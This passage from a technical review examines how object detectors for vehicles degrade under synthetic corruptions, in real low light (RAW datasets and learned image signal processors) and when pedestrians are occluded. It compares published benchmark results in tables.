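| Random occlusion | 35.8 | 43.1 | 10.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 27.3 | 33.2 | 8.0 |
| Fog | 17.4 | 22.3 | 2.7 |
| Black-and-white speckle | 16.6 | 21.3 | 3.1 |
| Motion blur | 11.2 | 14.9 | 0.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.5 | 4.6 | 0.7 |

Gaussian noise, a random error added to every pixel, removed more than nine in ten detections. Precision fell only slightly, from 76% to 71%. The few boxes the detector still returned were mostly correct, but it missed the rest of the road users.

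Even on undistorted images, the detector missed seven pedestrians in eight, probably because Lu counted a box only if its IoU reached 0.8. For the pedestrian 40 pixels wide in the earlier example, a box 5 pixels too far to one side already fails. In Lu's validation during training, which required an IoU of only 0.5, AP for pedestrians was 96%. Some of the losses in the table are therefore probably misplaced boxes rather than missed pedestrians, and a misplaced box is far less serious for emergency braking.

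The table also does not show that darkness and occlusion are harmless. Lu multiplied pixel values by a factor between 0.3 and 2, a small change compared with the difference between noon and an unlit road at night. The occlusions were randomly placed rectangles covering 5 to 30% of the picture, which left many objects entirely in view.

### Why small objects in busy scenes disappear first

Open-vocabulary detectors find whatever a user describes in words, such as "person with a pram", instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. In *VLOD-TTA* (2025), the mAP of one such detector, Grounding-DINO, came close to zero on COCO-C under strong noise and pixelation, even though these detectors train on far more images than ordinary ones.

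Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Onion*, tested six such detectors, in more than 40 versions, on images degraded by pixelation, motion blur and the shimmer of hot air. They measured robustness as the share of the clean score that remained, which is rPC for a single corruption. Under pixelation on COCO, the smallest version of YOLO-World fell from 37.5 to 5.3, keeping 14% of its score, while a large version of GLEE fell from 50.8 to 44.7, keeping 88%. Detectors with similar backbones had similar robustness, much as in the 2019 results. Rewording the text prompt to mention the poor image quality made almost no difference.

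Larger models were generally more robust, with correlations between size and robustness of 0.68 for pixelation and 0.77 for motion blur. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025), which tested open-vocabulary detectors on the 15 standard corruptions, found no simple relationship between the two. Pathak and colleagues attribute robustness more to the type and depth of the backbone than to size, which could explain the disagreement.

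The pictures mattered as well as the models:

- **Object size.** Objects of at least 96 × 96 pixels survived the corruptions better than those of 32 × 32 or less. The third level of pixelation shrinks the picture eightfold and enlarges it again, which leaves 12 × 12 real pixels of the first and 4 × 4 of the second.
- **Object count.** Detectors were very robust when an image contained a single object. Robustness began to fall above three objects and levelled off at around ten.
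- **Overlap.** How much the objects' boxes overlapped had hardly any effect.

The last result means only that pixelation does no extra harm where boxes overlap, because robustness here compares a corrupted image with the clean version of the same image. If one pedestrian hides another so well that the detector misses the second even in the clean image, corruption can't make detection of that pedestrian any worse. The effects of object count and object size are also hard to separate, because most of the objects in an image with 20 of them are usually small.

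The choice of test images therefore matters. About half the images in ODinW-13, a popular collection of 13 small datasets with subjects such as aquarium animals, mushrooms and potholes, contain only one object, compared with 12% in COCO. Only about 10% of its objects are very small, compared with 42% in COCO. At the fourth level of pixelation, detectors kept about 60% of their score on ODinW-13, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. A developer who tested only on ODinW-13 would greatly overestimate how well the detector would work in a busy street. Detectors also struggle with small objects in surveillance images. In *OD-VIRAT* (2025), a detector called DETR had an average AP of 63 for large objects and 17 for small ones under noise, motion blur, snow and warping, although small objects are harder to detect in clean images too.

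### What does "severity 3" mean?

The severity levels were chosen by people and don't share a common scale. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much the ImageNet-C corruptions change COCO pictures. At level 1, their figures convert to a typical change in pixel value of about 3 for spatter, 19 for Gaussian noise and 61 for frost, on a scale from 0 to 255. A higher level doesn't always change the picture more, either. Elastic distortion, which warps the picture, changes it about twice as much at level 2 as at level 3. It also moves the objects without moving the reference boxes used for scoring, so part of the measured loss is an error in the test.

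Matching corruptions by the size of the change would not solve the problem, because Michaelis and colleagues found that detectors tended to do *better* under corruptions that altered pixel values more. Fog changes nearly every pixel but leaves most edges in place, whereas scattered wrong pixels break up the local patterns that a detector's first layers respond to.

An mPC therefore depends on which corruptions and settings the benchmark includes. It can be used to compare two detectors on the same benchmark, but it doesn't estimate how much performance a detector will lose on the road. Results can differ widely even for the same type of noise. Lu's Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 5 to 20. The strongest setting was about as strong as the mildest level in COCO-C, yet recall fell by over 90%. The strict IoU threshold and training on KITTI alone may each explain some of this drop,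 but nobody has tested either explanation.

### Noise in the wrong place

COCO-C and Lu's study add noise to the finished image. In a camera, noise arises in the sensor, and later steps in the image signal processor (ISP) leave it blotchy and uneven. Lu's noise is independent from pixel to pixel and equally strong in a bright headlight and a dark coat. It isn't obvious which kind of noise is worse for a detector, because the ISP can remove useful detail along with the noise.

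Darkening a finished picture has the opposite fault: it leaves the SNR too high. Multiplying every pixel by 0.3, like changing the gain, keeps the SNR at its daylight level, apart from rounding. A camera that received 30% of the light would lose at least 45% of its SNR. Adding noise to RAW data before the ISP processes it avoids both errors.

Most benchmarks also apply one kind of damage at a time, whereas real conditions combine several. Becker and colleagues included 16 simulated camera and system failures in their tests of YOLOv10 and found that some caused abrupt losses in detection performance, unlike those caused by the usual corruptions.

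### Do artificial scores predict real ones?

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that do well on artificially corrupted images also do well on real images taken in poor conditions. They used segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, all trained on Cityscapes. They scored each model on the 15 artificial corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, a set of real street images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

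| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

They conclude that the average is a reliable proxy for comparing models, but the individual rows give less reason for confidence. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to the real condition it represents. The weak result for night is unsurprising because none of the 15 standard corruptions imitates a dark scene, and the "brightness" corruption makes images brighter. The wider set in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* does add a corruption for low light. A high correlation also shows only that the models rank in a similar order, not how much performance each one loses.

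The evidence for detectors is thinner. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on daytime images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos, and tested it on night images from the same collection. AP fell from 30.0 to 21.5, so the detector kept 72% of its daytime score, far more than the 33% kept on Cityscapes-C. Adding repainted training images, which had raised mPC on Cityscapes-C by 41%, improved the night score by only 5%, to 22.5. The repainted images helped much more on Foggy Cityscapes, where AP in the densest fog rose from 18.7 to 26.2, but that fog is computer-generated. Real rain had almost no effect on AP, probably because many of the pictures labelled "rainy" showed little more than a wet road.

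The main argument for artificial tests is that they can isolate a cause. Lu compares the method with a Chinese industry scheme for testing cars on real roads, where weather, speed, dirt on the sensors and wet surfaces all act at once. Road tests come closer to what safety requires, but they are expensive and can't show how much each factor contributed, so Lu recommends using both. Pathak and colleagues add that real degraded images with a matching clean version are nearly impossible to find. The 28% loss on BDD100K's night images, for example, could come from noise, blur, headlights, or different streets and traffic, and the AP scores alone can't separate these causes.

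## How well do detectors work on images taken in real darkness?

Daytime images darkened by software lack much of what appears in real night images, such as headlights, street lamps and blur from long exposures. Researchers have therefore photographed and labelled thousands of scenes in poor light. Most newer datasets consist of RAW images, because an image signal processor (ISP) can discard faint detail before the image reaches the detector.

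### What the datasets contain

The best-known older collection, ExDark (2019), has 7,363 ordinary photographs taken in conditions from twilight to near-darkness. The table lists the main RAW collections.

| Dataset | Camera or sensor | Bits per pixel | Scenes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOD | Sony RX100 VII, Nikon D750 | 14 | Night | 6,678 |
| LOD | Canon EOS 5D Mark IV | 16 | Low light | 2,230 |
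| ROD | Sony IMX490 | 24 | Day and night | 16,089 |
| AODRaw | Sony A7M3 | 14 | Daylight, low light, rain, fog | 7,785 |
| RAWDet-7 | Five sensors | 10 to 24 | Day and night | 32,552 |

The dataset sizes vary with the version. ROD's creators reported 25,207 images, but *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found only 4,053 day and 12,036 night images in the public release. The figure for NOD is the one used in *Dark-ISP* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2025), while *RAWDET-7* (Fatima, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) counts 8,363. RAWDet-7 combines ROD, NOD, PascalRAW (daytime images from a 12-bit Nikon camera) and a set of phone pictures from Zurich.

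The images in NOD, LOD and AODRaw come from cameras made for photographers. ROD's images come from a sensor made for cars, so they are probably closer to what a vehicle would record.

### How much does detection fall at night?

Wang and colleagues report separate scores for normal and low light on AODRaw. Cascade R-CNN, a detector trained on the camera's ordinary pictures, had an AP of 21.0 in normal light and 16.1 in low light. It kept 77% of its score, close to the 72% that Michaelis and colleagues measured on BDD100K's night images. Wang and colleagues' proposed RAW method, ILLRAW, raised the scores to 26.7 and 20.9, but the detector still kept only 78% of its normal-light score.

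Differences between the scenes can distort such comparisons. On ROD, Chen and colleagues tested a detector on RAW images whose only processing was to fill in the colours, and its AP was 36.1 by day and 54.5 at night. Darkness surely doesn't make cars easier to find, but the night set is three times as large and its scenes may be easier.

### Where does person detection break down?

Pais and colleagues sorted the people in AODRaw's real images into ten groups by the average number of electrons per pixel. mAP hardly varied between the groups. It was 32% in the darkest, with 3 to 34 electrons, and 28% in the brightest. After this puzzling result, they used simulated dimming on AODRaw, which avoids differences between scenes.

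In the test described earlier, the researchers removed electrons from bright images without changing the gain, and the detector failed completely below 3.5 electrons. In a further test, they raised the gain in proportion to the lost light, as a camera's automatic setting would. The table compares the two tests.

| Electrons per pixel | mAP, gain unchanged | mAP, gain raised |
|---|---|---|
| 965 | 29% | 29% |
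| 101 | 23% | 28% |
| 25 | 15% | 27% |
| 11 | 6% | 24% |
| 5 | 0% | 22% |
| 3 | 0% | 20% |

Most of the collapse therefore came from pixel values below the detector's training range, not from noise. With the gain raised, mAP declines gradually. At 3 electrons, shot noise alone limits a pixel's SNR to 1.7, yet the detector kept about two thirds of its mAP, presumably because it combines many pixels.

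Pais and colleagues also compared the simulation with real low-light images. They dimmed images of well-lit people to match people of similar size photographed in low light, in three batches of 500 pairs. The mAP was 31% on the simulated images and 30% on the real ones. It was 33% when they dimmed the images without adjusting the noise, so skipping that adjustment made the test slightly too easy.

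However, removing electrons doesn't add the motion blur of a long exposure or the glare of headlights. The dimmed images also started as the 500 most brightly lit examples. On a real road, a dark figure is often also distant, so it appears smaller in the image. In AODRaw's very large real images, mAP was only 11% for people whose boxes covered less than about 120 × 120 pixels, compared with 36% for the next size group.

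### Brightening or denoising the picture first

The simplest remedy is to improve the picture before it reaches the detector. In *DarkDet*, Li and Wang (2026) brighten each pixel with the curve

LE(x) = x + αx(1 − x)

Here x is the pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and α, between −1 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. A small network computes α for each pixel, and the program applies the curve eight times in a row.

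With α = 1, three rounds of brightening raise a dark coat from 0.05 to 0.34 and the slightly lighter wall behind it from 0.06 to 0.39. The difference between them grows from 0.01 to about 0.05, but noise of the same size grows just as much, so brightening works much like gain and doesn't improve the SNR. It also flattens the highlights, since a pixel at 0.9 reaches 0.99 after one round and is practically white after two. DarkDet keeps both the original and the brightened picture, and another small network learns how much weight to give each colour channel of each picture.

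Denoising aims to improve the SNR. SID, an influential method from 2018, trains a network to turn dark RAW images into clean, bright ones. Guo and colleagues ran it before a detector and compared it with an ordinary ISP. SID made the pictures cleaner but lowered AP on both datasets. On LOD, AP fell from 67.3 to 64.7 with the larger of two backbones and from 63.6 to 61.2 with the smaller. On NOD, it fell from 28.3 to 27.4 for the Sony camera and from 27.4 to 22.2 for the Nikon.

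### Training enhancement and detection together

SID is trained to reproduce a clean photograph, and nothing in its training rewards keeping a pedestrian's outline. Joint training instead aims to reduce detection errors. Each image passes through the enhancement network and then the detector, and the training program measures the error in the detector's boxes. It works backwards through both networks to calculate how much each setting contributed to that error, then adjusts the settings slightly to reduce it. If smoothing hides a distant cyclist, the enhancement network learns to smooth less, even if the picture looks worse.

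FeatEnHancer, which works this way, raised AP on low-bit versions of LOD from 59.1 to 64.3 in Guo and colleagues' tests. With the full RAW data it gave no benefit, scoring 67.0 against 67.3 for the ordinary ISP. On NOD it helped by 2.0 points for the Sony camera and 1.4 for the Nikon.

### How a learned ISP works

A learned ISP, which converts RAW data into a picture, is trained jointly with the detector. Guo and colleagues' Dark-ISP follows the same order of steps as an ordinary ISP but learns its parameters from the detector's errors.

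It starts with the RAW readings. Suppose a block of four pixels on a grey wall gives 10 for red, 20 for each of the two greens and 8 for blue. White balance multiplies red by 2 and blue by 2.5, so that all four become 20. The next step averages the two greens, which leaves three colours, and a 3 × 3 matrix then corrects for the way the sensor's filters mix colours. All three steps are multiplications and sums, so they combine into one matrix of 3 rows and 4 columns:

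I′ = C · B · W · I = P · I

I is the RAW data, W is the white balance, B is the averaging and C is the colour correction. An ordinary camera applies much the same P to the whole picture. Dark-ISP adds two learned corrections, one calculated from the whole image and one for each pixel, so it can process a lamp and the shadow beside it differently.

The second stage adjusts brightness with a curve. Dark-ISP builds the curve from simple polynomials of increasing order, up to the eighth, each of which leaves black at 0 and white at 1:

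F(x) = Σ C_k · f_k(x)

A small network computes the weights C_k for each pixel. The polynomials tend to produce curves that stretch dark values and compress bright ones, which makes the curve easier to learn from a few thousand images than an unrestricted one.

The last part is used only during training. The colour stage comes before the brightness stage, so the detector's error signal reaches it only through that stage. To guide the colour stage more directly, the program calculates the single matrix that would best turn the RAW data into the finished picture, and penalises the colour stage for pointing in a different direction from that matrix. This penalty is added to the detector's error with a weight of 0.01.

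On LOD, Dark-ISP reached an AP of 70.4, compared with 67.3 for the ordinary ISP. The colour stage alone scored 66.6 and the brightness stage alone 67.1, both below the ordinary ISP. Together they reached 68.7, and the training penalty added the remaining 1.7 points.

Using the full RAW data gave a larger gain. The ordinary ISP scored 59.1 on low-bit versions of the same images, about 8 points less than on the full data. On a simulated dataset, the full data gave almost no advantage (21.5 against 21.4). Guo and colleagues had made the simulated RAW images from finished photographs, which probably had no extra precision to preserve.

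Chen and colleagues' Task-Aware ISP does a similar job with only about 3,000 parameters. It brightens each colour channel by a factor based on the channel's average and spread, gives more weight to informative areas, and divides the image into 16 learned regions, each with its own brightness curve. On a desktop graphics card, it processes a 3,840 × 2,160 image in 26 milliseconds, compared with 158 milliseconds for RAW-Adapter, an earlier learned ISP.

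### Many sensors, or no picture at all

A learned ISP usually fits one camera, but Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *RAWild*, designed one that can train on images from several cameras at once. It first summarises the brightness distribution of each colour channel in 64 values. A network then uses this summary and the image to predict one brightness curve per channel for the whole picture and a coarse grid of local colour corrections. These corrections depend on brightness as well as position, so a dark coat and a bright sign in the same area can receive different ones.

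RAWild also limits each correction, which can multiply a colour channel by between 0.37 and 2.72 and mix in at most 5% of another channel. Without such limits, early mistakes in training could distort the colours and undo what the detector had already learned from ordinary photographs.

In ILLRAW, Wang and colleagues replaced the detector's first layer with one that reads RAW data without first turning it into a picture. Green pixels respond more strongly and preserve more detail in the dark, while red and blue ones saturate later in bright areas. The new layer extracts features separately from the green and the red-and-blue readings, then combines them according to an estimate of how bright each part of the scene is. It slowed Cascade R-CNN only from 40.8 to 38.1 images a second.

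The table compares each new method's AP with the AP from ordinary pictures and from the best earlier method in the same study. The rows use different detectors and scoring rules, so AP is comparable only within a row.

| Method | Dataset | Ordinary ISP | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-ISP | LOD | 67.3 | 67.9 | 70.4 |
| Dark-ISP | NOD (Sony) | 28.3 | 30.3 | 31.5 |
| Task-Aware ISP | LOD | 58.4 | 62.1 | 63.9 |
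| RAWild | LOD | 58.8 | 64.1 | 69.1 |
| RAWild | ROD | 41.8 | 47.2 | 55.4 |
| RAWild | AODRaw | 32.4 | 36.3 | 36.2 |
| ILLRAW | LOD | 59.4 | 62.1 | 62.3 |
| ILLRAW | AODRaw | 18.4 | 21.1 | 23.3 |

Every method beat the ordinary ISP in the study that introduced it, but the gains sometimes shrink or disappear when another group runs the test or the detector changes. When Liu and colleagues tested Dark-ISP on LOD, it scored 55.6, below the ordinary ISP's 58.8. The gain from their own method, RAWild, depends on the detector. With a transformer backbone, RAWild added only 0.1 to the ordinary ISP's 69.8 on LOD, but on AODRaw the same backbone raised RAWild's gain from 4 points to nearly 10.

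ILLRAW's results also depend on the detector. With the transformer-based Deformable DETR, training on AODRaw's RAW images without special processing raised AP from 16.6 to 20.5. ILLRAW's processing raised it further, to 22.3, but two earlier RAW methods scored 17.2 and 18.0, less than the 20.5 without special processing. A gain of a point or two on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method will help with a different camera and detector.

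### Does a better-looking picture help?

The clearest evidence that processing images to look good can hurt detection at night comes from ROD. Chen and colleagues tested two networks designed to produce good photographs, MW-ISPNet and InvISP. By day, both lowered the detector's AP by only about 3 points. At night, AP fell from 54.5 with minimal processing to 15.9 with MW-ISPNet and 11.9 with InvISP. Neither network was designed for ROD's 24-bit sensor, which may explain part of the drop.

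In one AODRaw scene, Wang and colleagues found that the camera's own picture had better colours and sharper edges than the RAW versions, but the detector missed most of the small objects in it, such as traffic lights. Two image signal processors (ISPs) that brightened the scene helped the detector in the dark areas but also led it to label trees as traffic cones.

People easily ignore some grain and enjoy smooth, bright pictures, but processing that makes an image look better to them may cause a detector to make errors. Smoothing may erase the few pixels that distinguish a distant pedestrian, and sharpening or invented texture may create an edge that resembles an object. Processing can make the recorded information easier to use or fill gaps with guesses based on other pictures, but it can't add information about the scene that the sensor didn't record.

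Detectors often perform worse on unprocessed RAW data than on ordinary images. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the ROD dataset, a detector scored 30.4 on plain RAW data and 41.8 on images processed by an ordinary image signal processor (ISP). Most RAW values fall in a narrow, dark range, and nearly all detectors start from networks trained on normal photographs, so making the image look more normal often helps. Guo and colleagues observed that Dark-ISP's output resembled well-lit photographs more closely than other methods' output did, although Dark-ISP was not trained to produce good-looking images.

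The two sets of results are compatible. A brightness curve that makes the picture look normal preserves most of the signal, while heavy denoising and reconstruction may not, so a developer has to test an enhancement method by running the detector on its output rather than by looking at the images.

### What RAW data costs

One ROD image has 2,880 × 1,856 pixels at 24 bits each, or about 16 megabytes, so a single camera taking 30 images a second would produce about 480 megabytes per second. An ordinary colour image with the same number of pixels, each stored as three 8-bit values, is just as large before compression, but compression normally makes it several times smaller.

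Fewer bits may be enough if a suitable curve spreads out the dark values before rounding. Fatima and colleagues tested this with MM-Grounding-DINO, a detector trained on ordinary images, without changing the detector. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, its AP was 21.5 on ordinary images and 9.2 on 12-bit RAW images with evenly spaced levels. With a logarithmic curve and one learned setting, its AP on RAW images was 23.0 at 6 bits and 16.1 at 4 bits. The advantage over ordinary images may be overstated, because Fatima and colleagues had to make the ordinary versions of the ROD images with a very simple ISP.

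RAW data also ties a detector more closely to its camera. An ordinary ISP converts different sensors' readings to a common colour standard, whereas RAW values change with the sensor's filters, gain and bit depth. Liu and colleagues varied the light's colour, the exposure and the bit depth in software, and detection got much worse as each moved away from the training conditions. When they trained and tested on a mixture of real sensors with 10 to 24 bits, RAWild scored 35.3, compared with 26.0 for the best earlier method. A carmaker that changes its camera supplier may therefore need new training images, or at least new tests.

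Labelled raw images are scarce. Even RAWDet-7 has only about 25,000 for training, and adding more is expensive because people or paid software must label them. Chen and colleagues ran tests on PascalRAW using only a tenth of the training set, about 210 images. Four of the five learned image signal processors (ISPs) did worse than simply filling in each pixel's missing colours, while their own did better by 0.2 points.

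The labels in NOD and ROD contain errors. Fatima and colleagues found a bicycle label in NOD where there was no bicycle, and a motorcycle in ROD labelled as a person. They relabelled all the images with a large detector, and 53 volunteers preferred the new boxes in 76% of comparisons.

The software that labelled AODRaw's images and the people who checked its work used the ordinary versions of the pictures. If a pedestrian is visible only in the RAW data, the reference labels probably have no box for that person, so detecting the pedestrian counts as a false alarm. Wang and colleagues report that ILLRAW found objects that AODRaw's labels had missed, including a traffic light in a dark area. Benchmark scores may therefore understate the value of RAW data in the scenes where it matters most.

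### When there is too much light

Learned ISPs seem to cope well with moderate overexposure. Wang and colleagues tested ILLRAW on brightened and darkened versions of PascalRAW. Its average precision was 88.7 in normal light, 88.5 on the overexposed images and 84.7 on the darkened ones. Even a detector trained on plain RAW data scored 87.7 on both the normal and overexposed images, but it fell to 80.3 on the darkened ones. However, the original images were well-exposed daytime photographs, and the small loss from overexposure may mean that the simulated overexposure was mild. Brightening the images also can't reproduce the haze that a low sun creates inside a lens.

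Results on real driving images are less reassuring. For *Edge-Assisted Object Perception for Autonomous Vehicles under Challenging Exposure and Blur Conditions*, Wang, Yao and Shi selected 800 images from their drives on American highways and local streets. The images, some taken in daytime, had moderate to severe exposure problems or blur. They trained YOLOv8n, the smallest YOLOv8 model, on 640 images and tested it on the other 160. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, nearly 90% of the model's boxes were correct, but it found only 62.5% of the cars and 28.2% of the trucks.

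The test has no clean images for comparison and doesn't separate glare from blur, so it can't show how much of the loss each caused. It also includes no pedestrians. A redesigned detector with transformer layers raised mAP by 1.5 points at the same threshold, but its average recall for the two classes was 45.2%, almost the same as YOLOv8n's 45.4%.

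## What happens when the object is partly or wholly hidden?

Even a very dark image contains a faint signal from every part of a pedestrian in view. But if a parked van hides the pedestrian's legs, no light from them reaches the camera, and neither a longer exposure nor better image processing can recover them. The detector has to recognise the person from the parts that are still visible. If the whole person is hidden, the car or robot can only allow for the possibility that someone is there.

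### Cars, crowds and dirty lenses

When an object such as a parked car hides part of a pedestrian, the pixels covering the pedestrian usually look nothing like a person. In a crowd, those pixels often show another person, so a detector may merge two people into one. Dirt on the lens covers the same part of the image as the scene moves, whereas the area hidden by a van changes as the car carrying the camera drives past.

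Feifel and colleagues propose a separate miss rate for each kind of occlusion. They used pixel-by-pixel labels to sort the pedestrians in the validation images of CityPersons, a set of pedestrian boxes for the Cityscapes street scenes. Of 2,549 pedestrians, 364 were hidden mainly by objects or the edge of the picture, 438 by other people and 130 by both. They left testing occlusion-specific detectors with these miss rates to later work. Their "foreground" group, meant to contain the most safety-critical pedestrians, excludes everyone in the three occluded groups. A child mostly hidden behind a parked car ten metres away would therefore not count as foreground.

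### Measuring how much is hidden

The usual measure of occlusion is the visibility ratio, the area of a box around the visible part of the body divided by the area of a box around the whole body. If a pedestrian's full box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall and a car covers the lowest 45 rows of pixels, the ratio is 0.55. CityPersons classes pedestrians as "bare" at 0.90 or more, "partial" between 0.65 and 0.90, and "heavy" below 0.65.

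Most CityPersons results are log-average miss rates:

LAMR = exp( (1/9) · Σ ln MR(f) )

MR(f) is the miss rate at f false alarms per image, and the sum covers the nine settings mentioned earlier. This is a geometric mean, which gives more weight to low values than an ordinary average. For two settings with miss rates of 60% and 15%, the geometric mean is 30% and the ordinary average is 37.5%.

The table shows published scores that Feifel and colleagues collected, in per cent. Lower is better.

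| Detector | Bare | Partial | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepLoss (2018) | 6.3 | 13.4 | 52.9 |
| CSP (2019) | 7.3 | 10.4 | 49.3 |
| NOH-NMS (2020) | 6.6 | 11.2 | 53.0 |
| PRNet (2020) | 6.8 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Beta R-CNN (2020) | 6.4 | 10.3 | 47.1 |
| BGCNet (2020) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 43.9 |
| Cascade R-CNN (2018) | – | – | 36.9 |
| F2DNet (2022) | – | – | 32.6 |

Hiding up to a third of a pedestrian's body raises these detectors' miss rates by a few percentage points, but beyond that the rates rise steeply. CSP's miss rate is nearly seven times as high for heavily occluded pedestrians as for bare ones. Papers usually quote the miss rate on the "reasonable" subset, which excludes anyone less than 65% visible. F2DNet misses 8.7% of pedestrians in that subset, compared with 32.6% under heavy occlusion.

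More recent results show the same pattern. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) trained YOLOv8x, the largest YOLOv8 model, on KITTI and tested it on 709 pedestrians. It missed 3% of the fully visible pedestrians, 10% of the partly occluded and 27% of the largely occluded. The occluded pedestrians were also farther away on average (16.9 metres against 13.2), so distance may explain part of the difference. These are plain miss rates, so they can't be compared directly with the log-average miss rates above.

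### How a detector loses someone who is half visible

The simplest reason a detector misses a partly hidden person is that some of the visual evidence is missing. The detector learns from training images that heads, torsos and legs tend to appear together, so when the legs are hidden, its confidence score may fall below the detection threshold.

The object in front also adds its own visual features to the detector's input. Many detectors, including those that Feifel and colleagues built, locate the centre of the whole body. If a car covers a pedestrian from the chest down, that centre falls on the car's bonnet, so the features there come from the car. Onyenweaku and colleagues found a similar effect in distance estimates. For one occluded pedestrian in KITTI, the height of the bounding box implied a distance of 20.8 metres, but a network that estimates depth from the image gave 13.6 metres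 because the nearest surface inside the box belonged to the object in front.

In crowds, a detector can find a person and then delete the detection. Suppose two people walk side by side, and the detector draws a correct box for each, 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, with the second box 10 pixels to the right of the first. Their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.6. The box for the person in front scores 0.9 and the box for the person behind scores 0.7. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) with an IoU threshold of 0.5 keeps the higher-scoring box and deletes the other as a duplicate.

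Raising the NMS threshold to 0.65 would keep the second person's box. But it would also keep an unwanted extra box for the first person, which is 9 pixels off and has an IoU of 0.63. No single threshold can separate the two cases, because the boxes of two people close together can overlap more than two boxes for the same person. Losing the second person's box may not matter if the car is already braking for the person in front, but it does matter if the two people separate, for example when a child behind an adult runs on into the road.

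### Which parts of the body matter most?

The visibility ratio doesn't show which part of the body is hidden. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) studied how detection varies with the hidden part, using eight detectors and 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. The labels mark 17 points on each body, mostly joints, as visible or hidden. For each point, the researchers compared the miss rate for pedestrians when it was hidden with the rate when it was visible, at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

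The average miss rate for all pedestrians was 22.5%. Hidden points on the lower body raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. The lower body is typically hidden when a person is behind a parked car with only the head and chest showing, which is how many people look just before they step into the road. People crossing are also usually seen from the side, and the miss rate for people in side view was 3 percentage points higher than for people facing the camera and 6.3 percentage points higher than for people facing away.

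These figures don't isolate the effect of hiding a single joint, because a car that hides the ankles usually hides the knees too. The small effect for the head is even harder to interpret, because a point also counts as hidden when the person's own body covers it. The eyes of anyone facing away are therefore "occluded" even if nothing stands between that person and the camera. So the small effect doesn't show that a detector works well when a sign covers someone's head.

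Occlusion affected some detectors much more than others. A hidden left ankle raised the miss rate by 6 percentage points for Cascade R-CNN and by 33 points for the general-purpose YOLOv12-X. Further training on CityPersons reduced this effect in the smaller YOLOv12-S from 33 points to 21, but its overall miss rate at the same threshold rose from 19.8% to 22.9%.

### Do designs for occlusion help?

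A part-based detector scores the head, torso and legs separately, so it can detect a person from the head and torso alone when the legs are hidden. Accepting partial evidence also makes it more likely to mistake a round sign on a post for a head and shoulders. Compositional models allow each patch of the image to belong either to a part of the object or to something in front of it. If a car bonnet covers the legs, the model treats them as hidden rather than counting their absence as evidence against a person.

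During training, RepLoss penalises predicted boxes that drift towards a neighbouring person, which keeps the boxes in a crowd apart. NOH-NMS estimates whether another person is probably nearby and, if so, deletes fewer overlapping boxes. In the CityPersons table, both have a slightly lower miss rate than CSP for bare pedestrians and a higher one for partial and heavy occlusion. This is weak evidence against them because each score comes from a different paper with its own network and training. But Cascade R-CNN and F2DNet have the best results for heavy occlusion in the table, so a strong general design may matter more than a special rule for crowds.

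*DensePed-Lite* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of NMS. If only a head is visible, a detector may give a box a high score even though the extent of the body is uncertain. If that box is badly placed, it can still outscore a neighbour's accurate box, and NMS may then delete the accurate one. The paper's detector predicts a range of possible positions for each edge of a box and lowers the score when that range is wide. Together with two other changes to the network, this raised recall from 67.8% to 71.3% on CrowdHuman, a set of crowded scenes with about 23 people per image, and from 51.3% to 52.9% on CityPersons. Precision also rose, so the gain didn't come simply from accepting more boxes. YOLOv11s, an ordinary detector that needs about four times the computation, still had slightly higher recall on both sets (71.9% and 54.1%).

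Attention layers give more weight to some regions of the image than to others, ideally to the visible parts of a person. MGAN, a detector whose attention is designed for occlusion, did poorly in Khoshkdahan and colleagues' test, missing 41.9% of pedestrians overall. A hidden ankle raised its miss rate by about 31 points. Low confidence scores may explain many of the misses, because MGAN missed only 15.1% of pedestrians when no confidence threshold was applied. Onyenweaku and colleagues added a different attention module to the small YOLOv8n, and AP for the hardest KITTI pedestrians fell by 5.5 points, though they trained the modified model only once.

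In one study, covering parts of pedestrians in the training images raised YOLOv8x's AP for the hardest KITTI cases by 4.1 points, but a similar method brought no gain on CityPersons. On 350 street images from Lagos, the detector trained on KITTI scored 44.8 without the covered pedestrians in its training images and 41.5 with them. Adding estimated depth as an input lowered AP even on KITTI.

Amodal prediction means drawing a box around the whole body, including any hidden part. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall at 15 metres is about 113 pixels high. If the box covers only the upper half, a distance estimate based on its height puts the person at 30 metres. Many detectors learn to predict whole bodies because their training boxes include the hidden parts. In the KITTI experiment, the typical predicted box was within 1% of the correct height at every level of occlusion,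 but 15% of the boxes for largely occluded pedestrians were more than 10% too short, compared with 1% for visible ones.

Onyenweaku and colleagues use this property to recognise when someone is partly hidden. They multiply the height of the box by the smallest estimated depth inside it, and a low result suggests that something stands in front of the person. In KITTI, this score ranked a heavily occluded pedestrian as more likely to be occluded than a visible one in 91% of pairs. A robot could respond to a low score by slowing down or leaving more room. But the method needs a box, so it can't help with the 27% that the detector misses. In a recording from their own robot on a real road, a warning based on the score worked no better than flagging the smallest boxes.

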